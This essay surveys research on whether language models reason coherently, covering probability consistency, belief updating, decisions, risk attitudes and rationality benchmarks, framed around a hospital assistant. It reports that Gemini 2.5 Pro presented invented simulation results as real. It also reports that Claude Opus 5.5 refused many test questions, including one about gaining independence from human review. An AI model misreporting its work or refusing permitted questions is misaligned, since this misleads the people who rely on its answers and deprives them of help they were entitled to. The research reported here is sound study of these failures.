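| Another estimate with weight 0.3 | 20% | 10% | 30% |
| Likeliest answer to each question | 30% | 40% | 30% |
| Weighted average | 21% | 25% | 46% |

A person in this position would average the estimates and give the coherent answers in the bottom row. A system that picks the likeliest answer to each question gives the answers in the row above, because two of the estimates agree on 30% for "A or B" and together outweigh the other. If it used those answers as prices for $100 tickets, a bettor could make a Dutch book against it and be certain to win $40.

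The same can happen with preferences. Suppose a model gives a weight of 0.4 to the ranking A > B > C, and 0.2 each to B > C > A, C > A > B, and C > B > A. It then prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, each with probability 0.6. These preferences form a cycle that a money pump can exploit. Committees that decide by majority vote can end up in the same cycle. Goldstein suggests that people could use money pumps to take resources away from dangerous AI systems.

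The "never" in Goldstein's title depends heavily on the assumption that the model is uncertain. If a model puts more than half its weight on a single ranking, and the system picks the most likely answer, the circle cannot arise. Goldstein replies that training rewards a spread of predictions and penalises extreme ones. But a weight just above half is not extreme, and GPT-5.2 passed Wasson and colleagues' 90% test in half of its sets of moral choices.

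Real systems usually sample their answers, which makes perfect coherence harder. Consider a system that puts a weight of 0.9 on one ranking of three options and 0.1 on the reverse ranking. If it compares each pair in a separate context, its three answers will form a cycle (such as A over B, B over C and C over A) 9% of the time. With weights of 0.99 and 0.01, this falls to about 1%. So Goldstein is right that a system that samples from an uncertain distribution will sometimes be incoherent, but these failures can be rare.

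### Reasoning, tools and a single conversation

A model that reasons before answering can write out the three estimates, average them and report 21%, 25% and 46%. It still produces every word by prediction, but its final answer no longer has to match the most likely estimate. Goldstein considers a similar case, in which an earlier stage inside the model does the averaging, and objects that the model would then have to be certain of the result. But the model would only need to make the average the most likely answer.

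Reasoning doesn't remove all of the inconsistency, because the assistant can start from different figures in separate conversations. On Monday, it may start from an 80% chance of success and tell the patient that figure. On Tuesday, it may start from 70% and tell the patient that the chance of failure is 30%. The arithmetic is correct both times, but the two answers add up to 110%.

The hospital could fix this by having the assistant save its estimate in the patient's file and use a short program to calculate the chance of failure from it. The answers would then agree in every conversation, unless the assistant ignored the file. Goldstein's conclusion about the model alone might still be true, but it would not hold for the system that the patient uses.

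Keeping everything in one context also helps, as Goldstein points out. Once a conversation contains the answers 30% for A and 40% for B, a capable model can infer that "A or B" must be 70%. But the answers may still depend on the order of the questions. If a patient asks about success first, an assistant might say 0.8, and then 0.2 for failure. If she had asked about failure first, it might have said 0.35, and then 0.65 for success. Each conversation is coherent, but the two give her different probabilities of success.

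Goldstein also has a deeper objection, which is that a person acts on a belief together with a desire, by judging which option is best, while a language model produces whatever words are likely. He thinks the internal representations that Herrmann and Levinstein look for cannot be beliefs unless they guide action roughly as human beliefs do. Written reasoning weakens this objection too. If a model calculates that the operation is worth 0.8 to the patient and staying as she is is worth 0.75, and recommends the operation because of that calculation, then its answer depends on value as well as probability. To check that the recommendation does depend on the calculation, a tester would have to change the values and see whether the recommendation changed accordingly.

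If reasoning models became more capable but kept contradicting themselves across contexts about as often as before, this would support Goldstein's view that the problem lies in the design. If the rate of contradiction fell steadily towards zero without memory shared between contexts, this would count against his view.

### Whether bad reasoning is evidence of no mind

Stoljar and Zhang concluded from a model's bad inferences that it does not think. In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) start instead from the everyday observation that ChatGPT understands and answers the questions people ask it. They argue that anything that reliably answers questions on a subject knows about that subject, and that anything that knows things also has beliefs. They also argue that answering is an action, and that actions involve intentions, which involve goals. They conclude that ChatGPT has a mind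 much like ours, though perhaps with some very strange parts.

The *performance–existence fallacy* is to infer from a system's bad performance that it has no mind. ChatGPT 3.5 once described the world record for crossing the English Channel on foot and then, when asked, explained that nobody could walk across. That is absurd, but eight-year-olds also contradict themselves and make things up, and nobody doubts that they have beliefs. Some biases even require beliefs, since a person must hold an opinion to cling to it.

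This is a good reply to anyone who infers from a few glaring mistakes that a model has no mind. The argument that models do have minds is less secure. Cappelen and Dever rely on people being very good at telling things with minds from things without them. Until recently, fluent answers came almost entirely from people, so we had little chance to get this wrong. Developers have now trained machines on human writing to produce such answers. Cappelen and Dever say that the mere possibility of misleading evidence shouldn't worry us, since a man standing over a corpse with a knife is probably the murderer, even though he might not be. But if we knew that someone was good at staging such scenes, we would want to look more closely.

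One of their examples uses a classic puzzle in which a farmer must ferry a fox, a chicken and a bag of grain across a river in a boat that holds only one of them at a time. When they told ChatGPT that the boat could carry everything at once, it still gave the old solution, with its unnecessary trips. A closer look might involve working out whether it reasoned badly or reproduced a familiar answer to a familiar-looking question.

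Social scientists have met similar puzzles when studying other cultures. In the 1930s, the anthropologist E. E. Evans-Pritchard described how the Azande of central Africa blamed witchcraft when a granary collapsed on people. The Azande knew that termites had eaten the supports, but they wanted to explain why the granary fell just when those people were sitting under it. Their belief was therefore more reasonable than it first appeared. In *The Problem of Apparently Irrational AI*, Browning and Theunissen (2026) propose borrowing the pragmatic and pluralist methods that social scientists developed for such cases. They think these methods can also help show when behaviour really is irrational and when a non-rational explanation is better.

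This suggests choosing the explanation case by case. If the hospital's assistant lowers its estimate whenever a scan shows a stiff valve, however the finding is worded, it is useful to say that the assistant responds to the scan. If it recommends whichever option is listed first, a habit of picking the first item predicts its behaviour better than any belief about surgery. The same model could do both. Pluralism would gain support if each kind of explanation predicted new behaviour well in its own area but not elsewhere. There would be little need for it if one kind predicted better everywhere.

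### Commitment to a norm

Fleig-Goldstein thinks that only a system with commitments can be answerable for its failures, and he wants a way to detect commitment without first finding beliefs or intentions. A driver who breaks the speed limit, for example, can still be committed to the traffic rules if she accepts criticism and tries to do better, while a car with a mechanical speed limiter obeys the rules without being committed to them.

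He holds that a system is committed to a goal if and only if it has a capacity he calls *meta-reflection* with respect to that goal. A system has this capacity if, when someone changes the limits it works under, it changes its strategy and continues to do as well as the new limits allow. Commitment can be partial. For example, one vegan will eat meat when there is nothing else on the menu, and another only when starving on a desert island. The second vegan is more committed if every situation that would make the second eat meat would also make the first do so, and some situations would make only the first do so. If each would eat meat in some situation where the other would not, there may be no way to rank their commitments.

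A tester makes the goal harder or easier to reach and observes how the system responds. GPT-3, told that 3 + 3 is 7, might apologise and agree. GPT-4 kept answering 6, which Fleig-Goldstein counts as evidence of a real but limited commitment to rational norms. He contrasts GPT-4 with image generators that drew an elephant when asked for a room without one, apologised, and then drew another elephant.

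One firm answer about 3 + 3 is weak evidence, because training could have fixed that reply without producing any flexible strategy. The hospital's assistant would provide stronger evidence if it also resisted a false correction about a drug dose, asked for a missing scan, and used extra time to check its sums. Even then, the tester would need to know how well a system with the same limits could have done, which nobody knows for most tasks. The test may also be too easy to pass. A chess program that searches deeper when it has more time and takes shortcuts when it has less seems partly committed to winning. Fleig-Goldstein accepts such commitments, but many people would want more before they blamed the program for losing.

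The test would be better supported if a model's success under one kind of pressure predicted its success under kinds the developers had not trained it for. If each new kind of pressure required its own training, the word "commitment" would describe only a set of separate habits.

### The model, the conversation, the role or the whole system

GPT-4 stuck to 6 in one conversation, but that commitment might belong to the model or only to the conversation. Goldstein and Levinstein discuss the idea that each session creates a separate agent. On this view, a session that plays chess has the goal of winning and no goal involving poetry, even if the same model wrote poems yesterday. They also mention the opposite view, that one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, explains all the different behaviour. The computer scientist Murray Shanahan and his colleagues compare a model to someone playing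 roles, as an actor might play a cautious doctor one day and a gambler the next without changing his own mind about risk.

Each choice changes what counts as a contradiction, and each fits some possible findings better than others.

| What someone judges | When two incompatible answers count against it | What finding would favour this choice |
|---|---|---|
| The model | When it gives them in any two conversations, whatever its role | Its estimates and preferences stay much the same across roles |
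| One context | When both appear in the same conversation | Early answers in a conversation predict later ones far better than answers from other conversations do |
| An assigned role | When the model gives both while playing that role, in any conversation | Estimates and preferences vary between roles but stay stable within each |
| The model with its tools | When the whole system gives both | Coherence disappears when someone removes the tools or the saved files |

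It is more natural to call a language model an agent when it uses tools. Goldstein and Levinstein point out that coding agents now break a large task into parts, write and test code, and change their plans when something fails. We can easily describe this behaviour in terms of beliefs about the code and a desire to finish the job. They see three complications: the user sets the goal, a new session usually starts without memory of the last, and the agent's behaviour comes from a mix of training and instructions with no clear order of priority. Saved files can supply the memory. The other two seem less serious for a judgement of practical rationality, since employees also pursue goals that others set and often have to reconcile conflicting instructions.

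Without deciding which of these is the real thinker, the hospital should evaluate the model as its patients use it: in the role of medical adviser, with access to their records, and across many separate conversations. A patient who gets one estimate on Monday and an incompatible one on Tuesday has reason to complain, even if each conversation was coherent. The same model might recommend operating at any odds when a novelist asks it to play a reckless surgeon. That gives the patient no reason to complain, but the hospital would have one if a patient's ordinary question could make its assistant switch to that role.

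## How coherent current models are when tested

Researchers have tested many models for coherence in their probabilities, decisions and preferences. The scores vary widely, partly because both the models and the tests differ.

### Probabilities of related events

Jian-Qiao Zhu and Thomas Griffiths reported in 2024 that language models gave incoherent probabilities. *From Prompts to Posteriors* points out that their tests used simple settings with only two events. In September 2026, Andrews and Sarkar published a harder test of newer models.

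Fifteen models estimated probabilities for a stock's next daily return in 100 cases, each a stock on a particular date between August and December 2025. For each case, the models received the stock's previous 60 daily returns. The next return could be a large fall, a small fall, a small rise or a large rise, with one standard deviation separating small moves from large ones. These four outcomes combine into 14 events that are neither certain nor impossible, such as a small move in either direction. The models gave each probability in a separate session, so they could not see their other answers.

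In one of the worse cases, a model gave a probability of 0.4000 to a small fall, 0.3833 to a small rise, and 0.8167 to a small move in either direction. The first two add up to only 0.7833. A bettor could buy tickets on the fall and the rise from the model, sell it a ticket on the small move, and keep 0.0334 whatever happened, a profit of about 0.011 per unit staked over the three tickets.

GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from August 2025, had the lowest average guaranteed profit of the fifteen models, at 0.0021. Newer and more capable models such as Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had higher averages. Moving GPT-OSS-120B's answers by about 0.2 percentage points would usually have made them coherent. Rounding explains almost none of this incoherence, because the models answered to four decimal places. At the other extreme, Mistral Small 3.2 averaged 0.1994, so its answers would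 have had to move by up to 20 percentage points.

The models differed much less in accuracy than in coherence. Their Brier scores all fell between 0.197 and 0.216, though the more coherent models tended to score better. Accuracy alone would therefore have shown little difference between a nearly coherent model and a very incoherent one.

Andrews and Sarkar then added short notes from the person asking, such as "I had coffee this morning, by the way". Other notes mentioned a phone battery at 70%, savings in the company or fear about the stock. Most of the notes increased incoherence, the worst by about tenfold. The two most damaging were an expression of optimism and an admittedly uninformed gut feeling that the probability was around 70%. The gut feeling may have done so much harm because it came with every question, so a model that leaned towards 70% for an event would also lean towards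 70% for its opposite.

The tenfold figure comes from GPT-OSS-120B, the only model given the notes. Ten times 0.0021 is about 0.02, still far below Mistral Small's average without notes. But patients rarely send a chatbot a question with nothing else, so a test without small talk probably makes a model look more coherent than it will be in use.

When GPT-OSS-120B answered all 14 questions together, its incoherence almost disappeared. Averaging five separate answers to each question helped only a little, because 95% of its answers were identical all five times. Random sampling therefore explains little of the incoherence between its answers to different questions.

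*From Prompts to Posteriors*, published in October 2026, reports a similar pattern for questions about politics, technology and other public events. It tests three rules: probabilities of exclusive and exhaustive outcomes must add up to 1, a narrower event can't be more probable than a broader one, and two descriptions of the same event must get the same probability. When models answered related questions in separate conversations, the violation rate was over 50% for almost every combination of model and rule. When they answered within one conversation, Gemini 2.5 Pro broke the rules in three of the 30 scenarios and Gemma 4 31B in one.

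These rates count small violations along with large ones, so a rate of 50% can come from answers that are only slightly inconsistent. The good results within one conversation are weaker evidence of coherence than they seem, since a model can fit each answer to its earlier ones.

### Updating on new evidence

*Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions in Large Language Models* (Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues, 2025) compared the probabilities that models gave after new evidence with the correct updates of their earlier ones. For some models, the average difference was as large as 30%. Models that were accurate or well calibrated on the task also updated incorrectly. In the heart patient's case, the scan showing a stiff valve should have lowered her credence in a cure from 0.8 to 0.5. An assistant that was 30 percentage points too high would still tell her 0.8.

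*From Prompts to Posteriors* shows how much a model's performance depends on whether it can reason before it answers. One test is set in an invented laboratory with eight classes of protein and six possible experiments. Every name and probability is new, so a model can't rely on memory. The model receives the starting probabilities and the exact odds of each experimental result, chooses an experiment, sees the result and updates the probabilities. An ideal Bayesian program does the same for comparison.

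Without reasoning, each of the five open models in this test ended up giving the correct protein, on average, at least 30 percentage points less probability than the ideal program did. With reasoning, Gemma 4 31B matched the program throughout. The reasoning models often used thousands of tokens to recheck an answer that was already right, and their remaining errors were mostly arithmetic slips.

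In a harder version, no exact formula gives the answer and a solver has to run a simulation. Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised this but had no way to run one, so it sometimes reported invented results as though it had. Once it could run Python code, it wrote a working simulation and did as well as the ideal program.

A second test used Twenty Questions, in which a model tries to identify an animal. The correct update after each answer depends on the model's own judgements, such as how likely the answer to "Does it swim?" is to be "yes" for an otter. The test can therefore check whether the model combines its judgements properly even if it knows little about otters. With reasoning, Gemma 4 31B stayed mostly consistent for up to ten answers.

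These results are strong evidence that language models can apply Bayes' rule. They are weaker evidence of how well a model would reason in the hospital, because the laboratory test supplies all the odds. The patient's assistant would first have to find the odds of a stiff valve in the medical literature, and it could make a mistake there even if its arithmetic was good.

### Acting on stated beliefs

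A model can report a sensible probability and then fail to act on it. If it gives a team a 70% chance of winning, for example, it should buy a ticket on the team priced at 0.60, not sell one. Pal and colleagues found that models in a betting market often bet against their own beliefs.

Medical decisions are harder to judge, because the right decision depends on how bad each possible mistake would be as well as on the probabilities. A model that puts the chance of heart disease at 30% and still diagnoses it may be treating a missed case as much worse than a false alarm. *Do LLMs Act Like Rational Agents?* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) presents a test for incoherence that doesn't assume anything about how a model values the outcomes.

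Suppose a model gives each of 200 patients a 30% chance of heart disease, and 60 of them have it. When asked in a separate context for a decision, the model diagnoses the disease in 45 of the 60 ill patients but only 35 of the 140 healthy ones. Its decisions must reflect information that the 30% leaves out. If 30% summed up everything the model had inferred about each patient's chances, treating a missed diagnosis as much worse than a false alarm could lead it to diagnose all 200, and indifference between the two options might lead it to diagnose some at random. But no weighting of the two errors could explain why it diagnoses ill patients so much more often than healthy ones.

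The reasoning also holds for a model that distorts probabilities, for example by treating 30% as 40%, since it would distort them in the same way for all 200 patients. But it assumes that the model treats a given mistake as equally bad for every patient. A model might treat missing the disease as worse in younger people, so Yamin and colleagues repeated one version of the test while allowing for the patients' details.

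The researchers tested GPT-5 with high and with minimal reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout. They gave each model 1,000 cases in each of four areas: heart disease, diabetes, fever in children and crying in children. For each case, the model could diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer. All 16 combinations of model and area failed the main test. When the researchers allowed for the patients' details, 12 of the 16 still had a statistically significant inconsistency.

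To see how serious the failures were, Yamin and colleagues predicted each model's decisions from its stated probabilities, then checked how much the predictions improved when they added information about who was ill. This information should not improve predictions of a coherent model's decisions. The table shows how much it reduced prediction error for GPT-5.

| Area | Minimal reasoning | High reasoning |
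|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 16.4% | 4.2% |
| Crying in children | 14.8% | 11.5% |
| Fever in children | 12.7% | 4.7% |
| Diabetes | 2.8% | 0.2% |

By this measure, more reasoning brought GPT-5's decisions closer to its stated beliefs in every area, though a different measure showed a larger gap for diabetes. DeepSeek's 22.8% on fever was the worst result in the study.

Part of the gap may come from imprecise reporting. When a model gave a probability for the same patient several times, its answers typically varied by about 0.1. A model with a stable belief would also fail the main test if it reported that belief imprecisely. The failures therefore show that the stated probability is not exactly the belief behind the decision, but such a belief may still exist.

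The models did better on a simpler test: as a model's stated probability of illness rises, it should become more likely to say "ill" rather than "healthy". There were no significant violations in 15 of the 16 combinations, the exception being Llama on diabetes. Choices about whether to defer followed the stated probabilities less consistently, except with GPT-5 on high reasoning. A doctor could therefore use these models' stated probabilities as a rough guide to what they will recommend.

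A model's decisions can also match its beliefs even when those beliefs are inconsistent with each other. Yamin and colleagues checked whether a model's overall probability of disease equalled the average of its probabilities for subgroups, weighted by how common it thought each subgroup was. All the models were usually much less consistent than a simple statistical program, and those whose decisions best matched their beliefs were no more consistent than the rest.

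### Consistent preferences

In 2023, Yiting Chen and colleagues reported that GPT-3.5's preferences were almost perfectly consistent when it divided budgets between two goods at varying prices, and that it scored higher than people did. The test was easy, because a shopper who always spends half the money on each good gets a perfect score without comparing anything. With only two goods, choices can't form a circle (A over B, B over C, C over A) unless two of them contradict each other directly, whereas with three goods they can. The scores also fell when the researchers described the choices differently. GPT-3.5 is now obsolete, so its results are little evidence about current models.

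*Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade et al., 2026) tested models more directly, with questions written for each of the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms behind expected utility: completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity. Models of several families and sizes satisfied the axioms more often when they reasoned before answering. The paper concluded that models often fail even basic requirements of rationality when they don't reason first, and that using them this way for economic decisions is unfounded.

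That verdict seems too broad given *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026), which tested twelve models that answered with a single token and had no chance to reason first. The models chose between investment portfolios described by an expected return and a standard deviation, which measures how far the actual return is likely to be from the expected one. Scores run from 0 to 1, and the table shows six of the twelve models.

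| Model | Prefers higher return with lower risk | Transitive | Treats identical portfolios alike | Unaffected by a worse third option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| GPT-4o | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.30 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.00 | 0.80 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.07 | 0.50 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.00 | 0.12 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.84 | 0.92 |

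A score near 0 for identical portfolios means the model almost always picked the same label, usually the first. This habit is harmless when the options are the same, but it can decide a close choice between different ones. Buchanan and Foster removed its effect from the transitivity scores by showing every pair in both orders and combining the results. They also used a narrow set of choices where only two numbers mattered. Both decisions help explain why their models look more consistent than those in *Sparks of Rationality*. Models that answered without reasoning also did worse on the moral comparisons of Wasson and colleagues, where no pair of numbers determines the choice.

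The last column concerns the *independence of irrelevant alternatives*, which is a different requirement from the independence axiom. Adding a third portfolio that is worse than both of the others should not change how strongly a model prefers one of those two. Gemma's score of 0.12 means that the odds of choosing one over the other changed about fifteenfold. A change that large could easily reverse the preference of a nearly indifferent model, but a strong preference could survive it, since odds of 1,000 to 1 could fall to 67 to 1.

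### Attitudes to risk

Expected utility theory allows people to be cautious or bold. Buchanan and Foster estimated each model's caution with the formula

V = μ − β(σ² + μ²)

where μ is the expected return in percent, σ is the standard deviation, and β measures dislike of risk. Consider a safe portfolio with a return of 6% and a standard deviation of 10%, and a risky one with 10% and 30%. Qwen 3 8B has a β of about 0.003, so it values the safe portfolio at about 5.6 and the risky one at about 6.9. Ministral 3 8B has a β of about 0.011 and would choose the safe one. All twelve models were risk-averse, but to such different degrees that two investors could get opposite advice from two models for no reason that either investor had given.

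Newer models show less of this caution. *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026) offered models a choice between a sure number of points and a gamble with a 50% chance of 20 points and otherwise nothing. It varied the sure amount from 5 to 15 to find where each model switched to the sure points. A *risk-neutral* chooser, who cares only about the average payoff, takes the gamble when the sure amount is 9 and is indifferent at 10. The study records the risk-neutral switching point as about 9.5. GPT-4.1 switched at 7.57, GPT-5.1 at 9.29 and GPT-5.6 at 9.49.

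The newest models were also hard to sway. The researchers changed the order of the options, the format of the answer and the wording of the question, and added irrelevant sentences. Leaving aside the most extreme fifth of the wordings, none of these changes moved the switching points of GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.6 by more than 0.2 points. Claude Opus 5 was the exception. Its switching point moved by between 0.4 and 1.5 points, depending on what changed. (Mikaelson and colleagues write at one point that Opus 5 was the more stable, but their figures show the reverse.)

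Their explanation is that most new models calculate each option's average payoff and choose the higher one, which gives the same answer whatever the wording of the question. Cautious behaviour could be just as stable when it followed a clear rule. When a scenario stated the consequence of a bad result, such as the closure of a bridge, models avoided the risk however the researchers rephrased the question.

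Rationality doesn't require risk neutrality about points, money or anything else that can be counted. In one scenario, a teachers' pension fund could earn a sure 6% a year or take an even chance of 12% or 2%. Opus 5 identified the gamble's higher average but chose the sure return, because a shortfall would hurt retired teachers more than a surplus would help them. This is a sound use of expected utility, which averages the value of outcomes rather than their amounts. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash were also cautious here, but in most other scenarios they only compared the averages. That method would produce poor advice for a patient who has adapted to an illness and would rather not gamble on treatment.

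The new models aren't risk-neutral about large sums either. When the gamble was worth $10 on average, GPT-5.6 Sol's minimum selling price was the full $10. When it was worth $10 million, the model's minimum was about 8% below that value. For Opus 5 and Gemini, the minimum was about 5% below the gamble's average value at the lower stake and 15% below at the higher one. A bank that tested a model with small amounts would therefore misjudge how it handled large ones.

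### Why the results differ

Newer models have usually had more training in reasoning, so it can be hard to tell whether that training or some other difference between generations made them more consistent. Mikaelson and colleagues kept the extended reasoning modes off when they compared generations of OpenAI's models, and the newer ones still did better. Arithmetic was rarely the older models' problem. In most model families, they stated the average payoff in at least 93% of the cases where they went against it, but then based their choice on some detail of the story. When the models followed the average, GPT-4o ignored the story in 35% of its answers and GPT-5.6 in 93%. Some of the gain in consistency has therefore come from ignoring the situation more often, which is an improvement only when the situation doesn't matter to the choice.

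An assigned role can change a model's choices more than a new model generation does. Tak and colleagues found that a small reasoning model, Qwen3-4B, followed average payoffs closely by default but almost never gambled when told to act frightened. The emotional roles also made it satisfy the axioms slightly less often. Combining answers from the frightened and neutral roles would make the model look very incoherent, although each role might be fairly consistent by itself. Choosing for someone else can have a similar effect. Kimi K3 switched to the sure amount at 9.60 points when playing for itself and at 7.76 when playing for a person. That difference isn't incoherent, since many people are more careful with others' money than with their own.

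Sensitivity to wording may come partly from learning to predict text. Dragonevskiy (2026), in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, considers training text from two equally large groups of writers, one asserting a claim and the other denying it. Suppose 80% of the formal text comes from those who assert the claim and 80% of the informal text from those who deny it. A perfect predictor of this text would give the claim a probability of 0.8 after a formal question and 0.2 after an informal one. Both are good predictions of what comes next, but the style of the question is no evidence about whether the claim is true. If the model used these probabilities as prices, a bettor could buy a ticket that pays 1 if the claim is true for 0.20 and sell it back for 0.80. More text of the same kind would not close the gap. The argument applies most clearly to pre-training, since later training that rewards correct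 answers in any style could narrow it.

Richer tests also reveal more faults. Adding questions about the same events can raise a model's guaranteed loss but never lower it, because the bettor can always ignore the extra tickets. Andrews and Sarkar showed that the connections between questions matter too, by comparing sets of eight loosely connected questions with sets of eight in which several answers had to add up to another. For GPT-OSS-120B, the connected sets raised the bettor's guaranteed profit by about 0.001 when the questions covered two stocks and by 0.002 when they covered two days. Losses on different sets of questions are therefore hard to compare, and a low loss on a few unrelated questions is weak evidence of coherence.

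### Training models to be coherent

Andrews proposed penalising incoherence during training but warned that a model could avoid the penalty by giving consistent nonsense. Dragonevskiy tried the idea on Qwen2.5-1.5B, a very small model, and found that the penalty could make its answers more coherent but could also produce the consistent nonsense Andrews had warned about.

Before training, the model's probabilities for a claim and its negation typically had a sum that differed from 1 by almost 0.5. Dragonevskiy trained it to answer factual questions while penalising it for the largest profit a bettor could make against its probabilities. This nearly eliminated the contradictions, but in two of the four runs the probabilities either became 0.5 for everything or became extreme and consistent but no longer matched the facts.

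He then added a penalty based on the Brier score for claims whose truth was known. In ten new runs, the typical gap fell to about 0.003, and factual accuracy was 85%, compared with 83% for models trained on the questions alone. Eight of the ten runs met his standard for stability. The Brier penalty alone reduced contradictions between a claim and its negation, but the betting penalty was needed to make the model give the same probability to a Russian yes-or-no question and an English true-or-false one.

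The method was less reliable on a larger model with 7 billion parameters (adjustable settings). Contradictions between claims and their negations disappeared, but factual accuracy fell to about 51% in one of four runs. Dragonevskiy also noticed that this model had looked almost perfectly coherent on his main measure before any special training, mostly because it was nearly certain about everything. Testers should therefore report a model's confidence alongside its coherence.

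Developers can also train a model to have a particular attitude to risk. Buchanan and Foster trained two versions of Llama 3.1 8B towards risk-aversion parameters (β) of 0.0001 and 0.0045, and measured 0.000087 and 0.00456 on new choices. Both versions treated identical portfolios almost perfectly alike. The effect of an irrelevant third option shrank in the nearly risk-neutral version and grew in the cautious one. A model with one fixed attitude to risk would be of limited use to a hospital, because patients' attitudes differ. The hospital would do better with a model that consistently applied the attitude each patient reported.

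Both experiments used models of at most 8 billion parameters. GPT-OSS-120B did so well when it was given all 14 events together that Andrews and Sarkar suggest training larger models to reason about related events before answering a single question, but they did not test this.

### How recent the evidence is

| What the researchers tested | Newest models included | Reasoning before answering |
|---|---|---|
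| Probabilities of related events (Andrews and Sarkar) | Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol | Default settings |
| Irrelevant notes (Andrews and Sarkar) | GPT-OSS-120B only | Default settings |
| Belief updating (*From Prompts to Posteriors*) | Gemma 4, Qwen 3.6 | Off and on |
| Decisions and beliefs (Yamin and colleagues) | GPT-5 | Minimal and high |
| Consistency of preferences (Buchanan and Foster) | Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemma 4 | Off |
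| Attitudes to risk (Mikaelson and colleagues) | Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash, Grok 4.6 | Mostly default settings |

None of these experiments produced scores for Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4. The oldest evidence is on whether models act on their beliefs, which matters a great deal to a hospital. It comes from the betting results that Pal and colleagues published in November 2025 for GPT-5, which is well behind the current models. GPT-5's decisions matched its beliefs more closely when it reasoned, so newer models may well do better, but researchers would need to repeat the test to find out.

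Mikaelson and colleagues tested Claude Opus 5.5, a recent model, but left it out of their analysis because it refused so many of the questions. One question asked it to choose between a guaranteed level of independence from human review and a gamble on a higher level. Whether it answered depended largely on the order of the options. It refused 89% of the time when the gamble came first and 1% of the time when the guaranteed option did.

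## Whether the standards can be combined into one verdict

A hospital that ran all of these tests on a new assistant would have dozens of scores to weigh in deciding whether to buy it. A single verdict, such as "rational" or "70% rational", would make the decision easier. Researchers have built tests broad enough to produce such a number, and their work shows how much the number depends on the testers' choices.

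### Benchmarks that measure many things at once

*Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models* gives models questionnaires, reasoning problems and games from six domains: psychology, cognitive science, decision-making, economics, game theory and collective rationality (how well groups cooperate and solve problems). It converts the results to a scale where 1 is the most rational and compares them with published results for people. The main experiments covered 20 models from 2022 to 2024.

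Larger models generally scored higher. In game theory, people scored 0.72 and the models ranged from 0.36 to 0.78, but only one model scored higher than people. Almost all the models beat people at cooperating and coordinating. The cognitive science tests also included a few newer models. On those tests, people averaged 0.58, OpenAI's o1 0.77 and DeepSeek-V3 0.79.

These averages combine scores from very different tests. Qwen-32B and GPT-4o both averaged 0.68 in cognitive science. Qwen-32B got a perfect score on a questionnaire by describing itself as a rational thinker, but only 0.17 on problems that require giving up a conclusion when new information arrives. GPT-4o got 0.86 on the questionnaire and 0.50 on the problems.

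The benchmark also rewards opposite behaviour in different domains. In a prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. When the players meet once or for ten rounds, *Rationality Check!* counts defecting as rational. When the game has no fixed end, the benchmark rewards high payoffs, which usually come from cooperating. Game theory can justify both rules, because the prospect of future rounds can make cooperating the better choice. But a model that always cooperated would fail one test and do well on the other, and its average score would suggest middling rationality when it had only followed a simple habit.

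*STEER* (Raman, Amouyal and colleagues, 2024) covers a narrower subject, economic rationality, and divides it into 64 "elements", from arithmetic to voting rules. Raman and colleagues wrote questions for 49 of them and tested 14 models. GPT-4 Turbo did best, answering 64% of the questions correctly, but it did no better than guessing on the harder game theory questions. Those results are now only of historical interest, but the reporting method is still useful. The user chooses which elements, subjects and difficulty levels count, and receives something like a school report card. Someone who wants a model to imitate people can give it credit for human biases. Raman and colleagues accept that this leaves no way to "globally" rank models.

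The two benchmarks score caution differently. Some questionnaires in *Rationality Check!* count taking fewer risks as more rational. STEER generally treats risk neutrality about money as the right answer, though its designers say they chose this for simplicity and not because it is always right. The same cautious behaviour could therefore raise a model's score on one benchmark and lower it on the other.

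A successor, *STEER-ME* (Raman, Lundy and colleagues, 2025), covers 58 elements of microeconomics, such as how a tax affects a market. Of the 27 models tested, o1-preview performed best on every element the researchers tried. A model that leads on every element also leads on every weighted average, so nobody has to decide how much each element matters to identify the best model. The weights matter when different models lead on different elements.

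### What an average hides

Suppose the hospital scores two systems, Ash and Birch, from 0 to 100 on each of the five standards.

| System | Coherence | Success | Response to evidence | Moral judgement | Social practice | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ash | 95 | 90 | 85 | 40 | 40 | 70 |
| Birch | 45 | 50 | 65 | 95 | 95 | 70 |

Ash reads scans well but plays down risks and dismisses questions. Birch is candid and welcomes questions, but it misreads scans and gives figures that don't add up. A surgeon who checks every scan herself could work with Birch. A research team that wanted private forecasts of how many patients would need beds next month might prefer Ash. Neither should advise the heart patient on its own, and a reader couldn't tell this from the average of 70.

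The winner depends on the weights. Ash leads 72.5 to 69.2 if response to evidence counts double, but Birch leads 74.2 to 65 if moral judgement does.

The overall verdict depends on the scale used to score each standard as well as on the weights. The least and most coherent models in Andrews and Sarkar's stock test had guaranteed losses of about 0.2 and 0.002. If a tester gives those losses 0 and 100 points, a loss of 0.02 earns 91 points on a linear scale but 50 on a logarithmic one, where each tenfold improvement earns the same number of points. Both scales rank the models the same way on coherence, but they could produce different overall winners.

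### Where the standards pull apart

Ash and Birch are invented, but a less coherent assistant can in fact be more accurate than a coherent one. Suppose 90% of a certain group of patients recover. An assistant that gives each of them a 0.9 chance of recovery and a 0.2 chance of no recovery is incoherent. Its average Brier score is still 0.095, far better than the 0.25 of a coherent assistant that answers 0.5 to everything.

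An AI system can also be coherent while pursuing bad aims. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025) measures "economic rationality" with Afriat's index. An assistant that always put the hospital's income ahead of patients' health could get a perfect score on this index.

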